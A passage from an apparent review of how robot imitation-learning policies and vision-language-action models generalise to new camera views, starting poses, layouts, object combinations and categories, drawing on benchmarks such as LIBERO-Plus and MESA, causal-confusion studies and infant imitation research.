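In these runs the training cameras covered the same range as the test cameras, so Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with part of the range left out of training. The agreement term still helped when the camera moved further around the scene, moved further away, or turned more than in training. But it hurt performance when the camera moved higher. A policy trained with pairs that covered elevations up to 8 degrees did worse at 15 degrees than one trained without the term. The narrower training range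 also lowered success from the original viewpoint.

On a real robot, three synchronised cameras recorded the demonstrations. From those camera positions, policies trained with the term succeeded in 79 of 90 attempts, and policies trained without it succeeded in 80. From three new positions, the counts were 67 with the term and 48 without it. This is good evidence of some tolerance to camera positions not used in training, though only for three tasks. The method needs pictures taken at the same instant from different cameras, which rules out most existing recordings made with a single room camera.

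### What a new view cannot supply

Learning to tolerate camera movement teaches a policy to give the same action when it views the same scene from a different angle, so it can't teach actions missing from the recordings. For example, the training runs for Fei and colleagues' fine-tuned model included no new starting poses of the arm, and the model's success rate from such poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

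These methods also can't recover what is hidden from the camera. In the real-robot study by Huang and colleagues, the hardest task was lifting headphones off a stand. From new camera positions, the better policy still failed in 16 of 30 attempts, mostly while lining up the gripper with the thin, partly hidden headband.

A camera on the robot's wrist lets a policy repeat a known movement in a new place, as long as the movement relative to the object stays the same. If a mug's handle now points at the wall, the robot needs a different movement, and a clear view of the handle isn't enough to produce it.

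Mounting the camera on the robot also builds in an assumption about what the demonstrator wanted. In a plain square workspace whose corners look alike, a policy without memory cannot use a robot-mounted camera to tell the top left corner from the others. Ten demonstrations of pushing a block from the bottom right to the top left can then teach it to push a block to the opposite corner, but not to the top left corner specifically. If the demonstrator meant the top left, the camera view leaves out information the robot needs.

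## How current large robot policies cope with shifts

Large vision-language-action models combine all three remedies. Developers train them on many tasks, often alter the training images, and usually give them a wrist camera as well as a room camera. Their results therefore help test whether the small policies in MAGICAL failed on rearranged scenes only because they had so little data. Scale has helped a great deal with new appearances. In the best recent models, it has also helped when objects or the arm start in new positions, provided the training data as a whole cover the workspace. The models still fail often on new combinations of familiar objects and actions, especially after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, and on kinds of object that no demonstration includes.

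### The case for scale

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which draws on more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 real-robot test runs. Performance in new environments with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects, meaning that each doubling removed about the same fraction of the remaining failures. For example, if going from 8 rooms to 16 cut failures from 40% to 30%, going to 32 would cut them to 22.5%. Extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. Four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon for policies on two tasks to succeed about 90% of the time in new environments.

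*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to household chores. Mobile robots running the model cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Only a few per cent of the examples in the first stage of training showed mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web. When trained on data from about 100 homes, the model did roughly as well in new homes as a version trained on data from those new homes.

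Plates are in different places in a new kitchen, so these results include behaviour shifts as well as new appearances. They are strong evidence that imitation can do more than reproduce the demonstrated scene. But the robots had already practised the chores, such as putting dishes in a sink, in many other homes. The tests show how the policies perform when varied training data covers the range of scenes they face, but not how they perform outside that range.

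### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus measures how much the performance of large models drops when one thing changes at a time. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 altered versions of LIBERO's 40 simulated tasks, 2,000 for each of seven kinds of change.

| Change | What varies | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position around the scene, direction | 1.01 to 2 times as far, 15° to 75° around, 2° to 10° of turn |
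| Robot's starting pose | Joint angles of the arm | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Instruction | Irrelevant detail, indirect descriptions, extra reasoning | Three kinds of rewriting by a language model |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | Four separate settings |
| Background | Walls and work surfaces | 950 textures |
| Image noise | Three kinds of blur, fog, distortion by glass | Five strengths of each |
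| Object layout | Objects added, or the target moved or turned | Additions from a set of 416 objects |

The joint angles are presumably in radians, which makes the range about 6 to 29 degrees. An indirect instruction might call a plate "the flat surface used for holding food".

All ten models tested were fine-tuned on LIBERO's ordinary demonstrations. Five are OpenVLA or versions of it, so the group is less varied than its size suggests. The table shows success rates in per cent.

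| Model | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT trained on all task sets together | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
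| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Camera changes and new starting poses reduced the ten models' performance most, by an average of 62 and 60 percentage points. Image noise lowered it by 40, lighting and layout changes by about 30 each, and rewritten instructions and new backgrounds by about 25 each. Individual models differed widely. New lighting lowered performance by only 6 points for one version of OpenVLA-OFT but by 72 for the original OpenVLA. Both had the same pretraining on about 970,000 robot recordings, so large-scale pretraining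 doesn't guarantee robustness.

According to the paper's abstract, performance falls from 95% to below 30% under "modest perturbations". "Modest" understates a camera move of 75 degrees around the scene, which is most of the way from a front view to a side view, even though the same arm movement still works. The camera score also combines such moves with turns of a few degrees, so it doesn't show how far the camera can move before performance drops. "Modest" is also doubtful for the largest changes in starting pose. If the gripper is 60 cm from the arm's base, turning the arm half a radian at the base moves the gripper about 30 cm.

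### Added objects and moved targets

The layout score combines the effects of adding objects to the scene and moving the target. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, five of the ten models, including π0 and π0-FAST, lost very little from the added objects. Performance dropped significantly when the target moved, even though the move preserved every relation mentioned in the instruction, such as a bowl being next to the cookie box. They conclude that the models had learned the target's usual position more than its identity.

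OpenVLA-OFT also largely ignored its instructions. It did about as well without any instruction as with one on the task set where each scene has its own target object. When the researchers asked for a different object in the scene, its success rate dropped almost to zero. For example, when told to pick up the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup, which had been the target in that scene during training. This partly explains why it tolerated reworded instructions in the main table.

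LIBERO's data make these habits easy to learn. Wilcox and colleagues point out that LIBERO confines each object to its own small region, and these regions don't overlap. During fine-tuning, a model can therefore locate an object about as well from a memorized position as from the camera image, whatever it learned earlier.

### What retraining fixed

The obvious response is to add the changes to the training data. Fei and colleagues did this by fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on the replayed runs, starting from the version trained on all the task sets together. This made the model far more tolerant of camera movement but had much less effect on how it handled some of the other changes. For the finished benchmark, they removed tasks that all or most models could solve, which left 10,030 test tasks. The table shows success rates on these tasks, in per cent.

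| Change | Before | After | Included in the new data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | Yes |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | Yes |
| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | Added objects only |
| Starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | No |
| Instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 | Yes |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | Yes |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | Yes |
| All tasks | 67.9 | 79.5 | |

The last column suggests that the gains differed because the new data covered the moved cameras closely but not the new starting poses. The data also left out moved targets, because the automatic method couldn't reliably produce correct movements for them. Replaying old actions under a new camera is image augmentation with a perfect image generator, and the large gain came where the old actions were still right. The experiment never tried teaching the robot what to do from a new pose, so it doesn't show that data can fix how a policy sees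 but not how it moves.

Results from a newer model, π0.5, suggest that starting poses aren't a permanent obstacle. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, quote another group's LIBERO-Plus scores for it. π0.5 scored 76.6% with new starting poses and 72.0% with moved cameras, compared with 6.0% and 13.8% for π0. Its overall score was 84.6%, above that of the specially retrained OpenVLA-OFT. Different groups tested the two models, and π0.5 differs from π0 in its training method as well as its data, so the quantity of data alone may not explain the improvement. Still, new starting poses require new movements, so a gain of about 70 points there is hard to reconcile with the idea that large policies only learn to ignore appearances.

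### Moving the target to the other half of the table

MESA, published in November 2026, avoids the main weakness of LIBERO's training data. Wilcox and colleagues scatter the objects across the table and add a different set of extra objects to each scene, chosen so that several familiar tasks are possible. A robot that sees an apple, a tray and a pan therefore needs the instruction to know what to do. When the researchers gave π0.5 random instructions, it succeeded only when the instruction happened to match the task.

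The single-arm training set has 7,000 demonstrations, 100 for each of 70 tasks, and the two-arm set has 6,833 across 57 tasks. MESA-Gen, the extended version of MimicGen, produced most of this data from fewer human recordings. One of the five test suites uses the training tasks with fresh layouts and extra objects. The other four change where the target starts, which version of an object appears, how familiar steps combine, or what category of object the robot must handle.

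The researchers fine-tuned seven models. One was a multitask diffusion policy trained from scratch, which never exceeded 2% success on a single-arm suite. Two others, PG-FM and PG-Bin, started from a vision-language model with no robot pretraining. PG-FM has the same design as π0, so comparing the two helps show the effect of robot pretraining. The table shows success rates in per cent for the stronger models and for GPT-6.1-Sol, a general language model with no training on these tasks.

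| Suite | PG-FM | GR00T-N1.6 | π0 | π0-FAST | π0.5 | π0.5, two arms | GPT-6.1-Sol, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 30.7 | 25.0 | 43.1 | 46.5 | 62.8 | 68.7 | 41.2 |
| New positions | 35.0 | 23.2 | 42.2 | 53.6 | 68.6 | 70.5 | 41.8 |
| New versions of objects | 22.7 | 22.7 | 34.0 | 39.1 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 43.9 |
| New combinations | 17.7 | 15.0 | 27.5 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 34.7 |
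| New categories | 7.7 | 14.1 | 11.6 | 8.4 | 26.4 | 18.6 | 52.4 |

Taken at face value, π0.5 does better with targets in new positions than in familiar ones. That is only because the suites contain different tasks. Ten tasks appear with the target in both places, and twenty appear with both old and new versions of an object. Averaging the published results for just those tasks gives a fair comparison:

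| Model | Usual half of the table | Other half | Usual versions of objects | New versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 73.0 | 68.6 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| π0-FAST | 60.0 | 53.6 | 49.6 | 39.1 |
| π0 | 64.6 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 34.0 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 46.0 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 22.7 |
| PG-FM | 40.6 | 35.0 | 29.2 | 22.7 |

π0.5 lost only 4.4 points when the target moved to the half of the table where that object had never started in training. Every position in the other half calls for a different reach, so this is much closer to MAGICAL's Layout test than to its Jitter test, and the drop is small enough to be chance.

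The training data explain much of this. The ten tasks use only tomatoes, rolling pins and water bottles, which the demonstrations kept on one side of the table, but the other 60 tasks used the whole table. The robot had therefore reached left for a lemon but never for a tomato. A new pairing of object and place is a much smaller gap than a part of the table that no demonstration covers. π0 had the same demonstrations and still lost a third of its score, so coverage from other tasks is not enough on its own.

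Robot pretraining didn't reliably provide that ability. PG-FM had no robot pretraining, yet it lost only 5.6 points, while π0 lost 22.4. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that some kinds of robot pretraining damage the sense of space that a vision-language model starts with, and that π0.5 and π0-FAST were trained in ways that protect it. This guess is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't test it.

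The two-arm version of the test changes which arm must act. Policies coped fairly well when a simple placement switched arms or a handover reversed direction, but not when the arm had to operate a cabinet on the opposite side. On the three cabinet tasks, π0.5's average fell from 40% to 10%. Opening a cabinet takes precise contact with a moving part, and a motion learned for one arm doesn't transfer well to the other.

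### More demonstrations or more tasks

Wilcox and colleagues also varied the amount of fine-tuning data. More demonstrations per task almost always helped, but π0.5 with 10 per task consistently beat π0 with 100, so under these conditions the choice of starting model mattered more than a tenfold increase in data.

Adding tasks had surprisingly little effect. The researchers roughly doubled the training set by adding 10 demonstrations of each of 736 further tasks, which used the same actions with different objects. They kept the number of training steps the same. The table shows success rates in per cent.

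| Suite | π0 | π0 with extra tasks | π0.5 | π0.5 with extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 43.1 | 43.4 | 62.8 | 59.0 |
| New positions | 42.2 | 54.4 | 68.6 | 69.2 |
| New versions of objects | 34.0 | 33.2 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| New combinations | 27.5 | 28.8 | 46.7 | 45.6 |
| New categories | 11.6 | 8.7 | 26.4 | 23.0 |

The main text describes none of π0.5's changes as statistically significant, but the paper's appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for the decline on familiar tasks and 0.04 for the decline on new categories. Because the number of training steps was fixed, each original demonstration came up about half as often, which may account for the decline on familiar tasks.

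The only clear gain was π0's 12-point improvement on new positions. Wilcox and colleagues treat it as an isolated result, and it may be, but we would also expect this gain if the extra tasks showed the policy more objects in more places. Those tasks added no new kinds of movement, and all their demonstrations came from the same generator, so the experiment provides little evidence about the kind of variety that Lin, Hu and colleagues collected.

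### New combinations of familiar parts

π0.5's score of 46.7% on new combinations in MESA averages very different results for four kinds of task. On eight single placements with new pairings, such as an apple on a plate after training with apples on trays and cheese on plates, it succeeded 69.5% of the time. On the 41 single placements it had trained on, the figure was 71.0%. Four tasks that asked it to open something and put a newly paired object in averaged 57%, against 54% for the trained tasks of that kind. Tasks that asked it to open something, put an object in and close it again averaged 33%, when training had included opening or closing but never both. Tasks with two objects to place, such as fish and garlic in the pan, averaged 4.5%. It could re-pair objects and destinations almost freely, but it couldn't string two familiar tasks together.

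After fine-tuning on LIBERO, the same model is far worse at re-pairing. In *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one element of a LIBERO task at a time, with 200 attempts for each kind of change. The table shows success rates in per cent. The last column shows results for π0.5 with a correction method added.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 | π0.5 with correction |
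|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| New destination | 13.5 | 5.0 | 40.5 | 96.0 |
| Different target object | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25.0 | 93.0 |
| Object never handled in training | 34.5 | 27.0 | 49.5 | 94.5 |
| Familiar task in another scene | 6.5 | 0.5 | 41.0 | 94.5 |

The difference between MESA and LIBERO probably comes from the fine-tuning data. MESA's scenes always allow several tasks, while most of LIBERO's scenes reveal the task without the instruction. The comparison methods that Zhang and colleagues tried succeeded mostly in the one scene where LIBERO teaches ten different instructions. The data used to fine-tune a large model therefore matters a great deal.

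The correction method, ReGuide, leaves the policy's parameters alone and works from outside it:

1. A perception module locates the object and the destination that the instruction names.
2. ReGuide adds up the policy's planned movements to predict where the gripper is heading.
3. If it is heading for the wrong object, ReGuide moves the arm to the right one and puts the gripper in a pose from which the demonstrations began handling similar objects.
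4. The policy takes over again with a fresh camera image.

ReGuide also limits later movements and helps finish a stalled placement. The 94% scores use exact object positions from the simulator. With positions estimated from images, average success on the changed tasks was 87.5%, compared with 39.0% for the uncorrected policy. On a real arm, with a policy fine-tuned on 250 demonstrations, the method raised the number of successes with new pairings and new objects from 15 to 90 out of 100 attempts.

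Two checks showed that π0.5 could still handle the objects in changed tasks and failed mostly because it moved the gripper to the wrong place. When the researchers only moved the gripper to the right starting pose and then left π0.5 to act alone, it grasped the object in 95.8% of attempts on eight changed tasks, up from 64.5%. When they kept ReGuide but replaced the policy's later actions with a fixed "descend and close" routine, success on the changed tasks fell from 94.5% to 38.1%.

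Tsagkas and colleagues found the opposite error on a real robot. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 16 demonstrations each of two actions, such as turning a carrot by 90 degrees and moving a banana back by 5 cm, and then asked it to perform each action on the other object. Each attempt earned one point for choosing the right object, one for the right action and one for finishing the task. Over four such pairs of actions, π0.5 scored 95.8% on the trained pairings and 38.2% on the swapped ones. A policy that always reached the right object but performed the wrong action would score 33.3%, and π0.5 mostly made this error. When asked to turn the banana, for example, it moved the banana back.

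These results are more consistent than they first appear. In LIBERO, the scene predicted where to go, so the policies went to the usual place. In the experiment by Tsagkas and colleagues, the objects' positions varied, so the policy had to find them, but the object still predicted the action. In both cases, the model learned what the training examples required and otherwise repeated its behavior from training.

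Tsagkas and colleagues changed the network to keep an object's appearance from determining the action. Their model, w²VLA, receives the object's name and the action's name separately. A frozen vision-language model turns the object's name into a map of where the object is, and training hides the detailed image half of the time. w²VLA scored 91.7% on swapped pairings of objects and actions. However, the map records positions in the image, so the model's score on LIBERO-Plus fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

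### How many combinations need demonstrations

Nobody can record every combination of object, destination and action. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set that works. Their simulated robot puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. They trained small policies from scratch except for a pretrained image encoder.

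Four objects, four containers and four buttons can be combined into 64 tasks. Four tasks are enough to show each object, container and button once, but policies trained on such a set succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at the other 60. Sixteen tasks are enough to show every object-container, object-button and container-button pair once. One way to choose them is to number the options of each type from 0 to 3 and use button (o + c) mod 4 for object o and container c, so object 2 in container 3 goes with button 1. Policies trained on a 16-task set that shows every pair once succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the unseen tasks. Training on all 64 tasks, with the same total number of demonstrations, gave 78.6%.

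Wang and colleagues connect this to an upper bound on how much the loss can rise when the mix of instructions changes. If l_i is one part of the instruction, l_₋i the other parts, p their frequencies in training and q their frequencies in the test, one term of the bound is

E ‖ q(l_₋i | l_i) − p(l_₋i | l_i) ‖₁

The double bars mean adding up the absolute differences, which gives a number from 0 to 2. Assume that all 64 tasks are equally common in the test and that l_i is the object. In the four-task set, each object appears with one of the 16 pairs of container and button, so the term is 15/16 + 15 × 1/16 = 1.875. In the 16-task set, each object appears with four pairs, so the term is 4 × 3/16 + 12 × 1/16 = 1.5. The term drops only slightly while success rises from 0.4% to 78.2%, so the bound is correct but too loose to explain the result. The number of pairs already seen was a better guide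 to which new tasks a policy could do.

The policies that failed had apparently learned the necessary skills and needed only a little more data to learn when to use them. For policies trained on the four-task set, one extra demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised success on the originally unseen tasks from 0.4% to 54.7%. Policies trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in much larger models, though nobody has repeated the coverage experiment at that scale.

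### New categories, and agents that were never trained on the tasks

Unfamiliar categories are the hardest of MESA's tests for the fine-tuned models. Wilcox and colleagues record whether a failed attempt completed some other task that was possible in the scene. With S the share of attempts that completed the right task and D the share that completed a wrong one, they define the language following rate as

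L = S / (S + D)

On single-arm tasks, π0.5 followed the instruction in 87.6% of trials with familiar objects and 44.1% with new object categories. It completed the instructed task in 62.8% and 26.4% of trials. If it was equally good at carrying out right and wrong tasks, it completed a wrong task in about 9% of trials with familiar objects and 33% with new categories. On that estimate, π0.5 completed the wrong task more often than the right one when the objects were unfamiliar, and many of its failures were competent movements applied to the wrong object.

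GPT-6.1-Sol showed the opposite pattern. It received camera images and arm positions, and output target positions for the grippers. On the two-arm suites, it succeeded in 52.4% of attempts with new categories, compared with 18.6% for π0.5 and 26.1% for GR00T-N1.6, the best of the fine-tuned models. Of the tasks it completed there, 79.5% were the right ones.

GPT-6.1-Sol scored higher on new categories (52.4%) than on familiar tasks (41.2%), but this isn't evidence that novelty helped, because it had no training on the benchmark and both suites were new to it. Part of the difference comes from the mix of tasks. The new-category suite has more simple placements and fewer handovers, and in the familiar suite the model succeeded at 64.1% of simple placements but only 26.5% of handovers. The different mix alone would raise its expected score to about 45%. The model was poor at operating cabinets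 and boxes (13.1%), and waiting for its replies took about 13 times as long as the robot's movements.

*Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (Pikus, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for such agents on a real two-armed robot. In its system, the language model names the relevant objects, a segmentation program and depth cameras measure where they are, and the model then outputs gripper positions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts across ten tasks, while MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 10. MolmoAct2 put a Rubik's cube in a bowl every time but always failed when instructed to put it behind the bowl, often dropping it inside instead.

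GPT-6 Astra scored 29 out of 30, at an average of 397 seconds and $4.87 per task. Pikus and colleagues got the same score from a much smaller model, at 146 seconds and $0.29 per task. Before any robot training, the smaller model's plan named the right objects, destination and order in 95% of simulated scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct. The researchers trained it by trial and error on 40 simple simulated tasks, with no human demonstrations, which raised the share of correct movement commands to 85%.

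These comparisons are between whole systems, and the results depend heavily on the equipment around the model. With different supporting software, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 11 of the 30 attempts. The agent is given measured object positions, so it doesn't have to find the target in a new place itself. ReGuide's perception module does the same job for π0.5.

Handing the instruction to a planner brings a different risk, because the policy may not see information it needs. Wang and colleagues tested a policy that received only the current step from a perfect planner. It generalised well when the steps were independent. In another task, two objects had to go into different containers, and the instruction named only the second container. The policy that received one step at a time couldn't know to leave that container free for the second object. A policy that received the whole instruction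 could learn to do so, and put the first object there much less often.

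## Why the remedies fall short: the argument and its objections

Toyer and colleagues expected that passing MAGICAL would take more information about the demonstrator's goal than demonstrations of a single task supply. They don't set this out as a formal argument, but their paper and later work suggest one with four premises:

1. Demonstrations from a narrow range of settings fit several rules that disagree in other settings.
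2. Training chooses among these rules by how easily they fit the data, not by what the demonstrator intended.
3. Each remedy excludes only the rules that break a relation its designer specified, or that the added data contradict.
4. A behaviour shift calls for actions that neither the data nor the specified relation supplies.

If all four premises hold, the remedies can widen the range of scenes a policy handles, but they can't make it pursue the demonstrator's goal outside that range. The first two premises hold up well for narrow data and ordinary training, but the other two are too strong.

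### Several rules fit the same demonstrations

Suppose the workspace is a square 100 units wide, with (0, 0) at the bottom left. In all ten demonstrations, a robot facing up pushes a red block from (80, 20) to (20, 80). The robot could have learned to push the red block to the top left corner, or to push whatever is in front of it 60 units forward and 60 units left.

| Scene | Corner rule | Forward-and-left rule |
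|---|---|---|
| As demonstrated | Red block reaches the corner | Red block reaches the corner |
| Red block starts 4 units further right | Reaches the corner | Stops 4 units too far right |
| Red block starts at (20, 20) | Reaches the corner | Runs into the left wall |
| Yellow block replaces the red one | Robot does nothing | Yellow block reaches the corner |
| Blue block in front, red block beside it | Red block reaches the corner | Blue block reaches the corner |

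Both rules choose the same action for every demonstrated image, so more demonstrations from the same start would not distinguish them. A single test can also mislead. If the demonstrator didn't care about colour, the cruder rule passes the yellow-block test and the corner rule, taken literally, fails it.

Probability theory makes the same point:

P(rule | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | rule) × P(rule)

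If two rules predict the demonstrations equally well, the demonstrations don't change the rules' relative probability. Only new evidence or a prior preference for one rule can make it more probable than the other.

New evidence may be easy to collect. A single demonstration from (20, 20) would exclude the forward-and-left rule, and someone who varied the starting positions at random would soon record a similar demonstration. The premise therefore applies to narrow data and is not evidence against imitation in general.

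Instructions are another easy source of information. "Push the block to the top left corner" excludes most of the wrong rules at once. But this supports the premise, because the instruction adds information that the demonstrations lacked. It also helps only if the policy uses it, and several large policies did almost as well on familiar scenes without any instruction. Instructions are also incomplete, and this one doesn't include driving around a glass in the way.

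A more serious difficulty is that Toyer and colleagues deliberately chose demonstrations from which a person could infer the goal, so the demonstrations were mostly sufficient for a learner with a person's background knowledge. In their household example, an owner who washes a purple cravat apart from white breeches might be following a rule about cravats or about dyes, and most people would guess dyes. Ambiguity alone therefore can't explain why the policies failed where people would succeed, and the explanation must also cover which rules the learner tends to adopt.

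### Training favours the rule that fits most easily

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car. A network learns to drive from images that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking. A network that never sees the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information. The researchers use the terms causal misidentification and causal confusion for this error, in which the policy treats an effect of the action as its cause.

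They tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and a one-legged hopping robot, and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One set of policies received the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a small number drawn on the screen. Another set had the same networks and demonstrations without that cue. All the policies reached almost zero error on demonstrations held back from training. The policies without the cue approached the demonstrator's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up.

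In Pong, the policies with the cue predicted held-out actions better than those without it, but played worse. Ranking the policies by prediction error, which training minimises, would therefore put the worse players first.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in a realistic video game, with and without a record of the car's recent path.

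| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot, but the network that predicted the demonstrator better drove only about half as far.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues demonstrated their method in simplified environments, with the misleading cue added by hand. It studies a version of the problem in which no cue has to be added, because a policy that receives several past observations can work out the previous action from them and learn to repeat it.

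Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues dispute the diagnosis itself in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021). They argue that the network in these experiments could observe everything that influenced the demonstrator, so there was no hidden common cause. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, plain cloning would find the right policy. They blame the failures on limited data, or on a network that can't represent the demonstrator's behaviour. The policy relies on a cue such as the previous action, makes a mistake, and then receives that mistake as its next input. When they repeated some of the experiments with better optimisation and different networks, cloning did reasonably well.

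This matters less to the premise than it may seem, because data covering every combination would include many images with the brake light on and the driver about to release the pedal, which narrow demonstrations lack. But the repeated experiments do show that the easiest rule depends on the network and the training method as well as the data. This fits Gerigk and colleagues' finding that some robot models took a shortcut almost every time, while another trained on the same demonstrations never did.

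### What infants bring to a demonstration

If the easiest rule depends on the learner, a learner with the right background might find the intended rule easiest. Toyer and colleagues point to 14-month-old infants, who they say can imitate despite changes of colour, shape and room. However, the study they cite, *Deferred Imitation Across Changes in Context and Object* (Barnat, Klein and Meltzoff, 1996), changed the room and the objects' size and colour but kept their shapes the same. Barnat and colleagues suspect that infants of this age rely heavily on shape when they carry an action over to a new object.

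In the main comparison, an adult pulled apart a toy dumbbell, pressed a recessed button with a stick and shook a plastic egg. One group of infants watched this inside an orange polka-dot tent, with brightly painted toys half the normal size. Ten minutes later they received full-sized, plain toys in a white room. The table shows the average number of the three actions that infants performed, with 12 infants in each group.

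| Group | Actions performed |
|---|---|
| Same room and toys | 2.58 |
| New room, sizes and colours | 1.42 |
| No demonstration | 0.33 |

The infants clearly carried over what they had learned after seeing each action only three times. But they also had a generalisation gap, as the changes removed about half the effect measured against infants who saw no demonstration. The correct action stayed the same throughout, so this was an appearance shift, and the study has no counterpart to MAGICAL's rearranged scenes.

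Infants aren't born with this ability, either. The review *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* describes three-month-olds who learned to control a mobile in their bedroom but showed no sign of remembering how in another room. Training in several places can overcome this. *The Development of Flexible Problem Solving* cites a finding that, among nine-month-olds, only those who could already crawl coped with a new toy and a new place at once. Some of what looks like a human prior may therefore come from varied experience, which engineers also hope to get from large robot datasets.

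It is less certain that infants infer intent than that they generalise. In one well-known test, an adult tries and fails to do something, and the child has to complete the action. Copying the adult's motion would only reproduce the failure. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children* found that autistic and typically developing children were equally able to complete the failed actions. However, researchers disagree about whether the test measures an understanding of intentions or of desires.

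In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) report evidence against the idea that infants reason about intent when they imitate. An adult switched on a light-box with their forehead, with their hands either visible or covered. A child who reasons about intent should copy the forehead action more often when the adult's hands were free, because the adult then had no need to use their forehead. An earlier study had found this pattern, but Heimann and colleagues found no sign of such reasoning, even though 50% of the older children and 42.4% of the younger ones copied the action, compared with 4.9% who did it without a demonstration.

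The infant comparison shows that a learner with enough background knowledge can generalise from very few examples, so the second premise is true of ordinary training but is not a law of learning. Pretraining gives robots some of this knowledge. π0.5 handled objects on an unfamiliar side of the table well, but π0 still learned a shortcut from a few dozen badly paired demonstrations. Pretraining changes which rule is easiest to fit, but training still does not select rules by whether they match what the demonstrator intended.

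### Each remedy excludes particular rules

In the block-pushing example, strong recolouring excludes rules that depend on redness, and small image shifts exclude rules that depend on exact positions in the picture. A camera on the robot excludes rules that depend on absolute position, which unfortunately include the corner rule. Multitask training excludes rules that the other recordings contradict.

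An engineer could apply all three remedies and still get a robot that pushes blocks into the left wall, because the forward-and-left rule still works under nearly all of these changes. The rule doesn't depend on colour, and it works despite small shifts and with a camera on the robot. Recordings of sorting or lining up blocks don't contradict it either, if each task has its own output layer.

Experiments contradict the premise that a remedy excludes *only* the rules its designer had in mind. Shifting and rotating MAGICAL's images helped cloned policies handle new colours, for example, and random crops helped a real robot handle new table textures. But these side effects are unpredictable and sometimes harmful, as when augmentation made MoveToRegion policies worse with new colours. A better version of the premise is that a remedy *reliably* excludes only the rules its designer had in mind.

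The designer doesn't always have to name the irrelevant factor. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then search for the subset that matters:

1. Represent the scene as n separate factors, such as positions and speeds.
2. During training, hide a random subset of the factors each time and tell the network which ones it has.
3. Run the policy with different subsets hidden and record the total reward, or ask the demonstrator for the right action in selected situations.
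4. Keep the subset that does best.

A set of n factors has 2ⁿ subsets, which is over a billion in Pong, where images are compressed to 30 numbers. The method therefore estimates the value of each factor separately instead of trying every subset. On MountainCar and the hopping robot, it recovered most of the lost performance within a few dozen trial runs. GAIL needed about 1,500 runs to do the same on the hopping robot.

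The search works best when each input describes one factor. After the researchers scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each mixed several factors, the score with demonstrator queries fell from −140 to −165.

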